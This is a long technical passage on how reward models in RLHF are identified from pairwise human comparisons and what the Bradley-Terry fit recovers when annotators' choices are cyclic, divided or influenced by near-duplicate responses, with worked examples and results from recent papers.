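Multiplying all the rewards and the noise level $s$ by the same positive number leaves this fraction unchanged. The 80% preference for A over B could come from a reward margin of 1.39 with a noise level of 1, or a margin of 13.9 with a noise level of 10. Bradley-Terry fixes the scale only by assuming that $s=1$, which makes the noise level the unit of reward.

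Comparisons determine only the ratio of the reward margin to the annotators' noise for each prompt. If the noise is the same for every prompt, its level only sets the unit of reward, although the unit matters later because the strength of the KL penalty is expressed in it. The ambiguity is more serious if noise varies between prompts. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer the better of two replies to a professor, and 80% also prefer the better of two explanations of a tax rule. The standard model gives both pairs a margin of 1.39. If annotators understand tax poorly and their noise is twice as large there, the second margin is really 2.77. The comparisons therefore do not show whether people care more about one difference or just judge it more reliably.

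### The shape of the curve

The logistic curve is also an assumption. If the noise has another distribution, some other increasing curve $F$ relates margins to preference probabilities. With the Gaussian curve of the Thurstone model, the margins in the worked example are 0.84 between A and B and 0.52 between B and C, in that curve's own unit. These match the observed 80% and 70% exactly, as the logistic margins do. For A against C, the Gaussian curve predicts 91.4% and the logistic curve predicts 90.3%. Developers would need about 2,800 comparisons of that pair for the gap to reach two standard errors.

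If the curve could have any shape, the two observed percentages would constrain the third much less. For any margins $a>b>0$, an increasing curve with $F(b)=0.7$ and $F(a)=0.8$ can take any value between 0.8 and 1 at $a+b$. Observing A against C would determine that value but not the ratio of $a$ to $b$, because for every ratio above 1 some increasing curve fits all three percentages.

More varied responses reduce this freedom. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, shows that with enough variety only the per-prompt shift and a single overall scale remain free, even when the curve is unknown. The proof uses the fact that margins add. Suppose two reward functions, each with its own curve, give the same preference probabilities. The margins of one must then be an increasing function $m$ of the margins of the other. For three responses, let the second reward's margins be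 $u$ between the first and second and $v$ between the second and third. The margin between the first and third is $u+v$, so

$$m(u+v)=m(u)+m(v).$$

The only increasing functions that satisfy this for all relevant values are $m(u)=au$ with $a>0$, so the two reward functions differ only by the factor $a$ and a per-prompt shift.

The theorem requires every possible margin $u$ to occur together with every sufficiently small margin $v$ in some compared triple. Three replies to one email are far from enough. The theorem also requires the same curve to apply to every prompt, so it does not help if noise varies between prompts.

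### Responses that nobody compares

In the comparison graph, each point is a response and each link joins two responses that people compared. Suppose a prompt has a fourth reply, D, and annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never compare A or B with C or D. Adding 5 to the rewards of both C and D changes no observed probability, because the reward difference across each link stays the same. Within a connected piece of the graph, the difference between any two rewards is the sum of the reward differences along a path of links between them. Unlimited comparisons of the linked pairs therefore determine the rewards in each connected piece up to a single added constant.

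The per-prompt shift is a special case. Annotators normally compare only responses to the same prompt, so the graph has at least one piece for each prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of a dataset that compares poems only with poems and code only with code. Such a dataset can't show whether a given poem deserves a higher reward than a given program.

In a typical dataset, each prompt has only two responses, so the data don't directly determine the reward of a third. The network scores the third by its resemblance to texts that people have judged, a tendency that *ResponseRank* attributes to the smoothness of neural networks. This often works, but it can fail when, for example, two solutions to a calculation look almost identical and only one is correct. Two networks can also fit every comparison equally well and still score a new response differently. *A Survey of Reinforcement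 Learning For Economics* (2026) treats reward differences as identified only where the comparison data cover the responses.

With unlimited data, one link is enough to join two pieces of the comparison graph. With finite data, the precision of the estimated rewards also depends on how well connected the graph is.

### Features that match within every pair

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the margin of a compared pair is $\eta^\top\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the set of weights and $\Delta=\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)$. If some direction $v$ satisfies $v^\top\Delta=0$ for every compared pair, then

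$$(\eta+kv)^\top\Delta=\eta^\top\Delta$$

for any number $k$, so the data cannot determine how far the weights extend in the direction $v$. Conversely, if two sets of weights fit all the preference probabilities, their difference must be such a direction. The weights are identifiable exactly when the feature differences span the whole feature space. A model with 4,096 features therefore needs at least 4,096 linearly independent differences.

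Liu and colleagues give the example of a constant feature, whose weight only shifts all the rewards. Features that describe only the prompt are also harmless, because their weights shift the rewards of all responses to a prompt equally. Features of the response can be more harmful. If both responses in every pair are in English, comparisons cannot determine how much reward a response should gain or lose for being in French, and a policy that can write French might exploit whatever weight the fit assigns.

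Two features can also vary in step. Suppose the more accurate response is always longer too, and each extra point of accuracy comes with 100 extra words. If $\Delta a$ is the difference in accuracy, with weights $w_a$ for accuracy and $w_\ell$ for each word, the margin is

$$w_a\Delta a+100\,w_\ell\,\Delta a=(w_a+100\,w_\ell)\,\Delta a.$$

The comparisons determine only the sum in brackets, so a reward for accuracy and a reward for length fit them equally well. To separate the two, developers need pairs in which the shorter response is more accurate, or in which length varies while accuracy stays the same.

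Assuming a form for the reward can also remove the ambiguity of per-prompt shifts. If response length were the model's only feature, comparisons within prompts would determine the weight on length. That weight cannot add a separate shift for each prompt, so the model's scores would be comparable across prompts. Their levels would be correct only if reward depended on length in the same way for every prompt. Neural networks are much more flexible, but their levels come from the same kind of assumption.

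### Dividing a reward among tokens

Developers might also want to know which tokens earned a response its score. Write the response's reward as a sum of token rewards:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{t=1}^{m}\rho(x,y_1,\dots,y_t).$$

Now assign any number $\Phi$ to each unfinished text, including the prompt on its own, and set $\Phi=0$ for finished responses. Change the token rewards to

$$\rho'(x,y_1,\dots,y_t)=\rho(x,y_1,\dots,y_t)+\Phi(x,y_1,\dots,y_t)-\Phi(x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

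When we add these up, the intermediate values of $\Phi$ cancel, and the total changes only by $-\Phi(x)$. This shift is the same for every response to the prompt, so the preference probabilities stay the same. Reinforcement learning researchers call this change potential shaping.

For example, suppose A and B both begin with "Dear". One scheme assigns 0 to this word, 2.23 to the rest of A and 0.85 to the rest of B. Another assigns 1.5 to "Dear", 0.73 to the rest of A and −0.65 to the rest of B. Only the second scheme rewards the greeting, but both produce the same comparisons because the totals are 2.23 for A and 0.85 for B in each.

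Skalse and colleagues prove several results of this kind for general sequential tasks. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions, and a fragment is part of one. In language generation, a complete response is a trajectory that starts from its prompt. The results for noisy comparisons assume that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with a known noise level. The table omits the rewards of steps that cannot occur, which comparisons never constrain.

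| What people compare | What remains free in the step rewards | Counterpart for whole responses |
|---|---|---|
| Any fragments, with noise | Nothing | None |
| Complete trajectories, with noise | Potential shaping with the same $\Phi$ at every starting state | Holds, but $\Phi$ can differ between prompts |
| Any fragments, without noise | At least the overall scale; at most any increasing transformation that keeps zero at zero, depending on the task | None |
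| Complete trajectories, without noise | At least potential shaping and the overall scale | Any increasing transformation of the rewards within each prompt |
| Gambles between complete trajectories, without noise | Potential shaping and the overall scale | Would hold, but with a separate scale for each prompt |

The results for fragments do not carry over because they rely on comparisons that nobody makes. Determining a single step's reward would require people to compare that step with an empty fragment, which has a reward of zero. The log-odds of their choices would then equal the step's reward in units of the noise. For text, this would mean asking people whether one token is better than no token.

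For complete trajectories, the theorem allows comparisons between different starting states, so $\Phi$ must have the same value at all of them. When annotators compare language model responses, both responses answer the same prompt. $\Phi$ can therefore take a different value for each prompt, which is the per-prompt shift described earlier.

Noisy comparisons determine more about a reward than noiseless ones. If everyone always chose the response with the higher reward, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C would produce the same choices as 100, 1 and 0. With noise, the share of people who choose B over A shows how close their rewards are. As Skalse and colleagues stress, this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Choices between gambles could supply similar information without noise. If someone who ranks gambles by their average reward is indifferent between B for certain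 and a 38% chance of A with C otherwise, B's reward lies 38% of the way from C's to A's.

### Fixing the level and the scale

Conventions like setting the average reward to zero are also standard in econometrics, where researchers commonly set the noise variance to 1 and the value of buying nothing to 0 (Gao, 2026). A convention is harmless when the developer uses only quantities that do not depend on it, such as whether one margin is twice another, but it adds no information about quantities that do depend on it.

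In the *Poolwise* experiment, subtracting each prompt's average score was a normalisation of this kind. Selecting responses across prompts by these adjusted scores assumed that the average response to every prompt was equally good. About a quarter of the variation in the HelpSteer ratings lay between prompts, so the assumption was wrong. After the subtraction, the reward models selected fewer responses from the prompts with the best answers and more from those with the worst. The size of the loss also depended on which language models had written the reference responses.

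Another remedy is to include a response whose reward is already known. Zeng and colleagues note that this makes the best-fitting reward unique. For a language model, developers would need such a response for every prompt, along with comparisons linking it, directly or indirectly, to the other responses to that prompt. They could give every refusal a reward of zero, but then refusing to explain how to make a bomb would get the same reward as refusing to explain how to make soup.

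Developers could also ask annotators to compare responses to different prompts. Each such comparison can join two pieces of the graph, so if each prompt's responses are already connected, $n-1$ well-chosen comparisons are enough to connect the responses to all $n$ prompts. This works only if annotators can make sense of the question. They may have no stable opinion on whether a good poem is a better response than an adequate piece of code, or they may answer by judging which prompt is more important.

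Absolute ratings determine both the level and the scale, if raters use the scale in the same way for every prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski separated the contribution of the level. For $n$ responses to one prompt with rewards $r_i$ and ratings $h_i$, let $e_i=r_i-h_i$. The squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e_i^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(e_i-\bar e)^2+(\bar r-\bar h)^2.$$

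A bar denotes the average over the prompt's responses. The first part depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt, and the second only on their average level. These two kinds of information complement each other. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources leaves less ambiguity than either one alone if neither source determines everything the other does.

The researchers trained otherwise identical networks with the correct average ratings, with averages shuffled between prompts, or without the second part of the loss. They then repeated the selection test on 1,123 held-out prompts. In networks with 1.7 billion parameters, training with the correct averages raised the mean rating of the selected responses by 0.12 points compared with training without averages, and by 0.11 compared with training on shuffled averages. The network trained without averages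 was slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt (76.1% accuracy against 75.3%). Conventional accuracy tests would therefore have given the higher score to the network that was worse at selecting across prompts. The test used ratings from the same dataset as the training, so part of the gain could reflect those raters' habits.

Some extra signals help estimate the margins between rewards. *ResponseRank* uses the time annotators take to decide, assuming that quicker choices indicate larger margins. This can improve estimates from limited data, but it still determines rewards only up to a shift.

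### Reward models with learned variance

Bradley-Terry can represent disagreement between annotators only as a small margin. If people split evenly between two responses, it gives both the same reward, whether everyone finds them equally acceptable or half love the one that the other half hate. A Gaussian reward model tries to distinguish these cases by giving each response a mean reward $r$ and a spread $s$, the standard deviation of its appeal. The preference probability is then

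$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\Phi_N\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi_N$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below a given value.

Modelling each reward with a spread as well as a mean makes identification harder. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that adding a constant to all the means, or multiplying all the means and spreads by the same positive number, leaves every preference probability unchanged. Because people only compare responses to the same prompt, the constant and the multiplier can differ between prompts.

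Fixing both by convention would still not be enough for most datasets. A prompt with $K$ responses has $2K$ means and spreads, of which $2K-2$ remain unknown after the two conventions, and only $K(K-1)/2$ preference probabilities to determine them. Two responses give one equation for two unknowns, and three give three equations for four unknowns. There are at least as many equations as unknowns only when a prompt has four or more responses. With fewer, separating mean from spread depends on how the network generalizes from other prompts.

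Fang and colleagues propose adding two threshold questions about each response, which they call anchors. For example, annotators could say whether a response is acceptable and whether it is excellent. Let the thresholds be $\tau_1<\tau_2$, and let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the shares of people for whom the response's appeal exceeds each one:

$$q_1=\Phi_N\!\left(\frac{r-\tau_1}{s}\right),\qquad q_2=\Phi_N\!\left(\frac{r-\tau_2}{s}\right).$$

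Write $z_1$ and $z_2$ for the values at which $\Phi_N$ equals $q_1$ and $q_2$. The equations become $r-\tau_1=sz_1$ and $r-\tau_2=sz_2$. Subtracting the second from the first removes $r$, so

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+sz_1.$$

In the running example, suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and B has mean 0 and spread 1. The table shows two possibilities for A that fit the observed 80% preference equally well.

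| Mean of A | Spread of A | Prefer A to B | Find A acceptable | Find A excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.19 | 1 | 80% | 98.6% | 57.5% |
| 1.88 | 2 | 80% | 92.5% | 67.0% |

The threshold answers distinguish the two cases. In the second row, $z_1=1.44$ and $z_2=0.44$, so the spread is $2/(1.44-0.44)=2$ and the mean is $-1+2\times1.44=1.88$. The shares of people who find A excellent and who find it unacceptable are both larger than in the first row.

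One threshold would not be enough, because multiplying each response's spread and the distance of its mean from the threshold by the same factor would leave both the threshold answers and the comparisons unchanged. The second threshold fixes the scale. That scale is still a convention, since developers choose the values −1 and 1, but it no longer depends on the noise. The method also assumes that "acceptable" and "excellent" mark the same levels of reward for every prompt. If people expect more of a poem than of an email, the recovered rewards will include that difference in standards.

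The researchers prove that the estimates approach the true means and spreads as the data grow. Their bound on the error is proportional to $n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, where $n$ is the size of the smaller of the comparison and anchor datasets, $\alpha$ measures how smooth the true functions are, and $d$ is the number of features. With $\alpha=2$ and 4,096 features, doubling the data would reduce the bound by only about 0.03%. The result shows that the method can work in principle, but not how much data a language model needs.

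In simulations with known rewards, the anchored model recovered both the means and the spreads, while a Gaussian model trained only on comparisons did not. The anchored model kept its advantage even when the researchers corrupted 40% of the anchor labels.

The researchers had no human answers to threshold questions for the language experiments, so they scored each response with an existing Skywork reward model or one of two DeepSeek models acting as judges. They placed the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. The table gives the accuracy of 8-billion-parameter reward models on RewardBench and PPE's human preference test. The two training datasets contain several human votes for each pair.

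| Reward model | MultiPref, RewardBench | MultiPref, PPE | HelpSteer2, RewardBench | HelpSteer2, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 72.6% | 60.4% | 87.1% | 60.4% |
| Gaussian without anchors | 78.3% | 60.9% | 88.2% | 60.4% |
| Anchors from Skywork | 82.9% | 61.3% | 88.0% | 61.5% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 60.5% | 88.8% | 61.8% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.1% | 61.0% | 87.6% | 61.3% |

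The anchored models scored 2 to 5 points higher on RewardBench than the Gaussian model without anchors when trained on MultiPref, but almost no higher when trained on HelpSteer2. On human preferences, the differences ranged from −0.4 to +1.4 points.

Some of the gain may come from copying a stronger model instead of from better identification. The Skywork model that supplied anchor labels scored 93.1% on RewardBench, and none of the competing methods received its labels. Copying cannot explain all of the gain, because models trained on anchor labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher than its own 81.7% on RewardBench and 57.6% on PPE. A fairer test would give the same labels to a Bradley-Terry model.

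When the researchers picked the best of up to 64 responses, scoring each one cautiously by subtracting a multiple of the spread from its mean led to better choices, as judged by a separate reward model. It is less clear whether the spreads measure human disagreement. The equations require the share of people who think a response passes each threshold, but a single automatic judge gave each response one fixed answer. The estimated spread may therefore partly reflect how hard it was for the network to predict the judge's score.

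## What the fit returns when people do not choose as the model assumes

The model is misspecified when no reward function could reproduce the annotators' choices. With enough data, the fit still converges to particular rewards, which depend on both what the annotators prefer and which pairs the developers show them.

### When a single reward can reproduce the choices

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out when a Bradley-Terry reward exists. There must be a positive number $h(x,y)$ for each response such that, for every pair that people compare,

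$$\frac{P(y\succ y'\mid x)}{P(y'\succ y\mid x)}=\frac{h(x,y)}{h(x,y')}.$$

The reward is then the logarithm of $h$. With three responses this comes down to a single check, because the numbers cancel when we multiply the odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A:

$$\frac{h(A)}{h(B)}\cdot\frac{h(B)}{h(C)}\cdot\frac{h(C)}{h(A)}=1.$$

The worked example passes this check only if 90% of people prefer A to C, as the fitted model predicted. If only 60% did, no reward would match all three percentages, although majorities would still rank the responses A, B, C.

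One way of making pairs guarantees that a Bradley-Terry reward exists. Suppose a strong writer produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a weak writer produces them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The two work independently, and the developers always record the strong writer's response as the winner. A then beats B with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and B beats A with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the odds are 3 to 1. If $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the distributions of winning and losing responses, the reward is

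$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)},$$

or 1.10, 0 and −1.61 for A, B and C. Nobody has judged any of the responses here. The reward measures how much more likely the strong writer is to produce a text than the weak one, so if the strong writer happens to like bullet points, bullet points will raise the reward.

Pukdee and colleagues also prove a converse, that whenever a Bradley-Terry reward exists, some pair of independent writers would produce the same preference probabilities. The real data need not have arisen that way. When people choose between two drafts from the same language model, the winner and the loser are generally dependent even if Bradley-Terry holds exactly, so dependence is a reason to suspect misspecification but does not prove it.

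Preference data can contain a cycle when people make the winner of each pair by editing the loser. Suppose one editor turns C into B by adding an apology, a second turns B into A by adding an explanation, and a third turns A into C by cutting everything except the new date. Each records the edited version as the better one. The dataset then has B beating C, A beating B and C beating A, which no reward can reproduce. This pattern could not arise if a strong writer wrote the winners and a weak writer independently wrote the losers, because the strong writer would produce the same mix of responses whatever the weak writer had written.

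### The closest Bradley-Terry model

To see what training does in such a case, collect all the comparisons of one pair. If people prefer the first response with probability $p$ and the fitted rewards imply probability $q$, the average loss on this pair is

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)=H(p)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ is the loss that remains even with a perfect prediction, and it does not depend on the rewards. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no distributions, which is zero only when $q=p$. Averaging over pairs gives the theorem of Pukdee and colleagues. With unlimited data, the loss is

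$$L(r)=\text{constant}+\mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y,y'\})\sim w}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)\Big],$$

where $w$ is the comparison distribution, which gives how often each pair goes to annotators. Training therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preference probabilities, and a pair counts in proportion to how often people compare it. If a Bradley-Terry reward exists and the network can represent it, the divergence falls to zero and the weights stop mattering. Otherwise the weights help decide the answer.

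The result is easier to picture when each response has its own freely adjustable reward. Setting the derivative with respect to $r(x,y)$ to zero gives

$$\sum_{y'}w(y,y')\,\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)=\sum_{y'}w(y,y')\,P(y\succ y'\mid x).$$

The right-hand side is the total share of comparisons that $y$ wins, and the left-hand side is the share that the fitted model predicts. The fit matches how often each response wins overall, but it may be wrong about which opponents each response beats.

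Pukdee and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial data with 16 items and a known reward between −1 and 1. They generated one set of comparisons from the Bradley-Terry model. In a second set, they added up to 20 three-way cycles per prompt, in which A gained wins against B, B against C, and C against A. Each response gained as many wins as it lost, so the closest Bradley-Terry reward did not change. The table gives averages over five runs.

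| Comparisons | Error in reward, no cycles | Error in reward, cycles | Error in preference probability, no cycles | Error in preference probability, cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 5.4 points | 9.2 points |
| 32,768 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 2.9 points | 7.2 points |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

The rewards approach the same target with and without cycles, but with cycles the predicted probabilities are still off by 6.6 percentage points after 131,072 comparisons. The test confirms which rewards the fit approaches, but it was not designed to assess whether those rewards are good. The results also suggest that misspecification is hard to notice because the rewards look equally well behaved in both cases. To find the gap, developers would have to compare predicted shares with observed ones, which requires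 several judgements of the same pair, and most preference datasets have only one per pair.

### Cycles and the choice of pairs

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. If developers compare the three pairs equally often, every response wins half of its comparisons, so the fitted rewards are all equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair.

Now suppose nobody compares C with A. The margins between A and B and between B and C are both $\ln(7/3)=0.85$, which match the data perfectly. Because margins add, the model predicts that A beats C 84.5% of the time, but the true figure is 30%. The next table varies the number of C–A comparisons while the other two pairs stay equally common.

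| C–A comparisons for each A–B comparison | Order of the fitted rewards | Predicted share preferring A to C |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C | 84.5% |
| 0.1 | A, B, C | 77.9% |
| 1 | All equal | 50.0% |
| 2 | C, B, A | 42.0% |

Everyone's preferences are the same across the rows, yet the order of the rewards reverses. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that if developers tune a model, collect comparisons of its new responses and fit the reward again, the reward can shift simply because the tuned model produces different pairs of responses.

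Group preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the classic example from voting theory, the Condorcet paradox. A third of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

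An annotator with a consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". If all annotators are consistent, the shares who agree with each statement therefore add up to at most 200%. The 70% cycle adds up to 210%, so at least some annotators must be applying different standards to different pairs, perhaps judging A against B on tone and C against A on length. Munos and colleagues note that researchers have long argued over whether individuals have cyclic preferences.

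### Annotators who want different things

Disagreement can distort the reward even with only two responses, where no cycle is possible. Suppose 60% of annotators favour A over B by 2 units of reward, the other 40% favour B by 4 units, and each person follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. People in the majority group choose A 88.1% of the time and people in the minority group choose it 1.8% of the time. Developers who do not know which group an annotator belongs to see A win with probability

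$$0.6\,\sigma(2)+0.4\,\sigma(-4)=0.528+0.007=0.536.$$

The fitted margin is $\ln(0.536/0.464)=0.14$ in favour of A. The mean margin across the population is $0.6\times2-0.4\times4=-0.4$, which favours B.

The mean margin is negative even though A wins most comparisons, because the logistic curve flattens at large margins. Once someone chooses B almost every time, a stronger preference for B hardly changes their choices. If the minority favoured B by 40 units instead of 4, the mean margin would move from −0.4 to −14.8, but A would still win 52.8% of comparisons.

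The example shows that fitting one reward can settle a dispute between a mild majority and a strongly opposed minority without the developers noticing the dispute. B is not necessarily the right response, because reward is measured in units of the noise in a person's choices, so the minority's larger margin may mean only that it chooses more consistently.

No algorithm can, in general, recover the mean reward from such data. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that for any algorithm there is a population whose mean reward it misses by an arbitrarily large amount, even with two annotators, two responses and unlimited comparisons. For example, if both annotators have a margin of 1.1 in favour of A, they choose A 75% of the time. If one has a margin of 10 and the other is almost indifferent, they also choose A 75% of the time on average, but their mean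 margin is 5. Raising the larger margin to 20 makes the mean 10 and leaves the data practically unchanged. An algorithm must return the same answer for the same data, so its error can be arbitrarily large. According to the paper, this does not contradict earlier positive results, which rely on people comparing enough different responses.

### Borda counting and near-duplicates

When every pair is compared equally often, the fit's result resembles that of an election by Borda count. Each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it, which amounts to scoring candidates by their average share of pairwise wins. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Hadfield-Menell and co-authors (2023) proved that standard preference learning implicitly combines annotators' views by this rule whenever the data contain hidden context, which is anything that affects the feedback but isn't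 recorded, such as who gave it.

The result follows from the win-matching equation. If every pair is equally common, the equation's right-hand side is proportional to the response's average win rate. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate. Procaccia and colleagues derive a similar equation for the fit with a ridge penalty.

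An option's average win rate depends on which other options it is compared with, so adding a duplicate can change the Borda ranking. In a new set of preferences, suppose B beats both A and C 60% of the time and A beats C 75% of the time. B ranks first, with an average win rate of 60% to A's 57.5%. If a near-copy of C is added, which people treat just like C and which ties with it, A's average rises to 63.3% while B's stays at 60%, so A ranks first.

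| Response | Average win rate among A, B and C | Average win rate after adding the copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 57.5% | 63.3% |
| B | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| C | 32.5% | 38.3% |

B's fitted reward is initially 0.07 above A's. After the copy is added, A's is 0.11 above B's, because A is now compared with its weakest opponent twice. Nobody's preferences have changed, and a majority still prefers B to every other response.

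Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a sufficiently close copy of a response changes the rewards by an arbitrarily small amount. They prove that the standard regularised fit lacks this property. Near-copies could therefore change the rewards without anyone intending it, because language models often produce several versions of much the same answer. People who can add responses to a dataset could also manipulate the reward by adding near-copies.

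Their remedy weights each response by the fraction of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset, then multiplies the loss for each pair by both responses' weights. In the example, if C and its copy each take half of C's original weight, B again leads by 0.07. The split need not be even. For three responses at corners of a square, they calculate weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-copy of the third is added, the copy gets 0.395 and the original keeps only 0.025, while the other two weights barely change. The researchers prove that the weighted fit is robust if each annotator gives similar responses similar rewards.

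The method's main drawback is that developers have to define the distance between two texts and the space of all possible responses. The method also gives a large weight to a response unlike any other, whether it is insightful or garbled.

The researchers tried both fits on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model, gpt-4o-mini, wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward at first, but descriptions about art had the highest after the researchers added near-copies. The weighted fit gave roughly the same rewards both times. The researchers built this case to show the problem and do not claim that it is common. They expect ordinary answers to this prompt to be more balanced.

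### Judging by regret instead of summed reward

Even when annotators want the same things, the model can be wrong about how they turn what they want into a choice. This matters most for tasks with many steps, where annotators compare short segments of behaviour. The standard model assumes they prefer the segment with the larger sum of rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading straight for the wall but has not yet hit it, so it has lost no reward. In the other, the car escapes a crash with a scrape and loses a little reward. The first clip has the higher sum, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

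They propose that people compare regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total future reward of someone who acts optimally from state $s$. If actions have predictable results, a segment that starts in $s_0$, ends in $s_k$ and collects rewards $r_0,\dots,r_{k-1}$ has regret

$$V^*(s_0)-\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r_t+V^*(s_k)\Big).$$

The car that is about to crash has a very low $V^*(s_k)$ and therefore a high regret. The preference probability is the logistic function of the difference in regret.

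Regret also makes the reward easier to identify. Suppose a player loses 1 point per step until reaching a goal. Adding 2 to every step's reward makes avoiding the goal forever the best plan. This leaves comparisons of equally long segments by summed reward unchanged, because both sums rise by the same amount, but it changes the segments' regret, which depends on the best plan. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always determine which policies are optimal, whereas comparisons based on summed reward may not. The proof relies on only optimal segments having zero regret, so it requires annotators who can recognise optimal behaviour.

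To see which account describes people better, the researchers taught volunteers a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, with rewards expressed in dollars. After removing those who had not understood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. Regret fits better, but a loss of 0.57 means that the model typically assigned a probability of only about 57% to the choice a person made. When the researchers used these preferences to learn rewards, regret led to near-optimal play more often when data were scarce, and both models did well with larger datasets.

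The two accounts agree for single responses from a language model. Each response is one action that ends the task, so its regret is $\max_{y'}r(x,y')-r(x,y)$. The maximum is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between their regrets. The distinction would matter if annotators compared unfinished conversations or the first few steps of an agent's work.

### Training people to fit the model

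Developers could also keep the model and change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with similar games in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. When they displayed each segment's summed reward or regret, people's choices followed the corresponding model more closely. The experiment is only a proof of concept, because displaying those numbers requires knowing the reward developers are trying to learn.

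Training people to choose as the model assumes is more practical. The researchers taught ten people to calculate summed reward and ten to calculate regret, and compared them with ten untrained people. Both kinds of training made choices fit the intended model significantly better. Regret training also improved the learned reward function, but the rewards learned from people trained on summed reward did comparatively poorly despite the better fit.

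In a follow-up, people trained on the delivery game judged a different game with a spaceship and new rewards. Training on summed reward carried over, but training on regret did not. The researchers suspect fatigue was the reason, since the regret group reported more trouble concentrating. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects in some settings but not others.

These methods aim to change how people express their preferences without changing what they prefer. They would help little with the population split between A and B, because its members already choose exactly as Bradley-Terry assumes.

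### Doing without a single reward

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, a network that takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a person prefers the first. This model can represent the 70% cycle, and with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, it learns the true probability for every pair that people compare, however often they compare it.

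The difficulty is deciding what to do with it, because there is no longer a score to maximise. The researchers look for the policy whose responses do best against the strongest possible rival policy:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

This is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player gains by switching strategy alone. In the 70% cycle, the equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time and wins half of its comparisons against any rival. In the example with near-duplicates, it always gives B, however many copies of C there are. For the divided population, though, it always gives A, because A wins 53.6% of the time. Like the fitted reward, the equilibrium does not reflect how strongly the minority objects.

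Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium reflects diverse preferences better than reward maximisation does. When three groups of nearly equal size want different things, maximising a reward can put all the probability on one response, while the equilibrium spreads it almost evenly. The difference is smaller in practice because a KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy when rewards are nearly equal.

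Picking the best of 500 responses takes 500 scores from a reward model, while comparing every pair takes 124,750 comparisons. Training avoids comparing every pair by treating the problem as a game. At each step, the policy writes one response and a mixture of the current and reference policies writes another. The policy's reward is the estimated probability that its response is preferred. In a test on summarising text, a large language model acting as judge preferred the best version of this method to ordinary RLHF 59.8% of the time, but this fell to 28.4% with a mixture closer to the reference policy. The researchers say the experiment does not establish which approach is better, partly because the reward model and the preference model may differ in quality.

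Developers could also keep rewards but fit one per person or group. If the labels recorded group membership, they could recover both margins in the divided population, 2 for A and 4 for B. They would need enough comparisons from each person, or a reliable way of grouping people, and they would have to know whom the model is talking to. A model that gives everyone the same response would still need a rule for combining the rewards, and the problem of comparing units between people would remain. Hadfield-Menell and co-authors use a less demanding method, estimating a distribution of scores for each response so that a wide spread can reveal hidden context. In their experiments, this also made chatbots significantly less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

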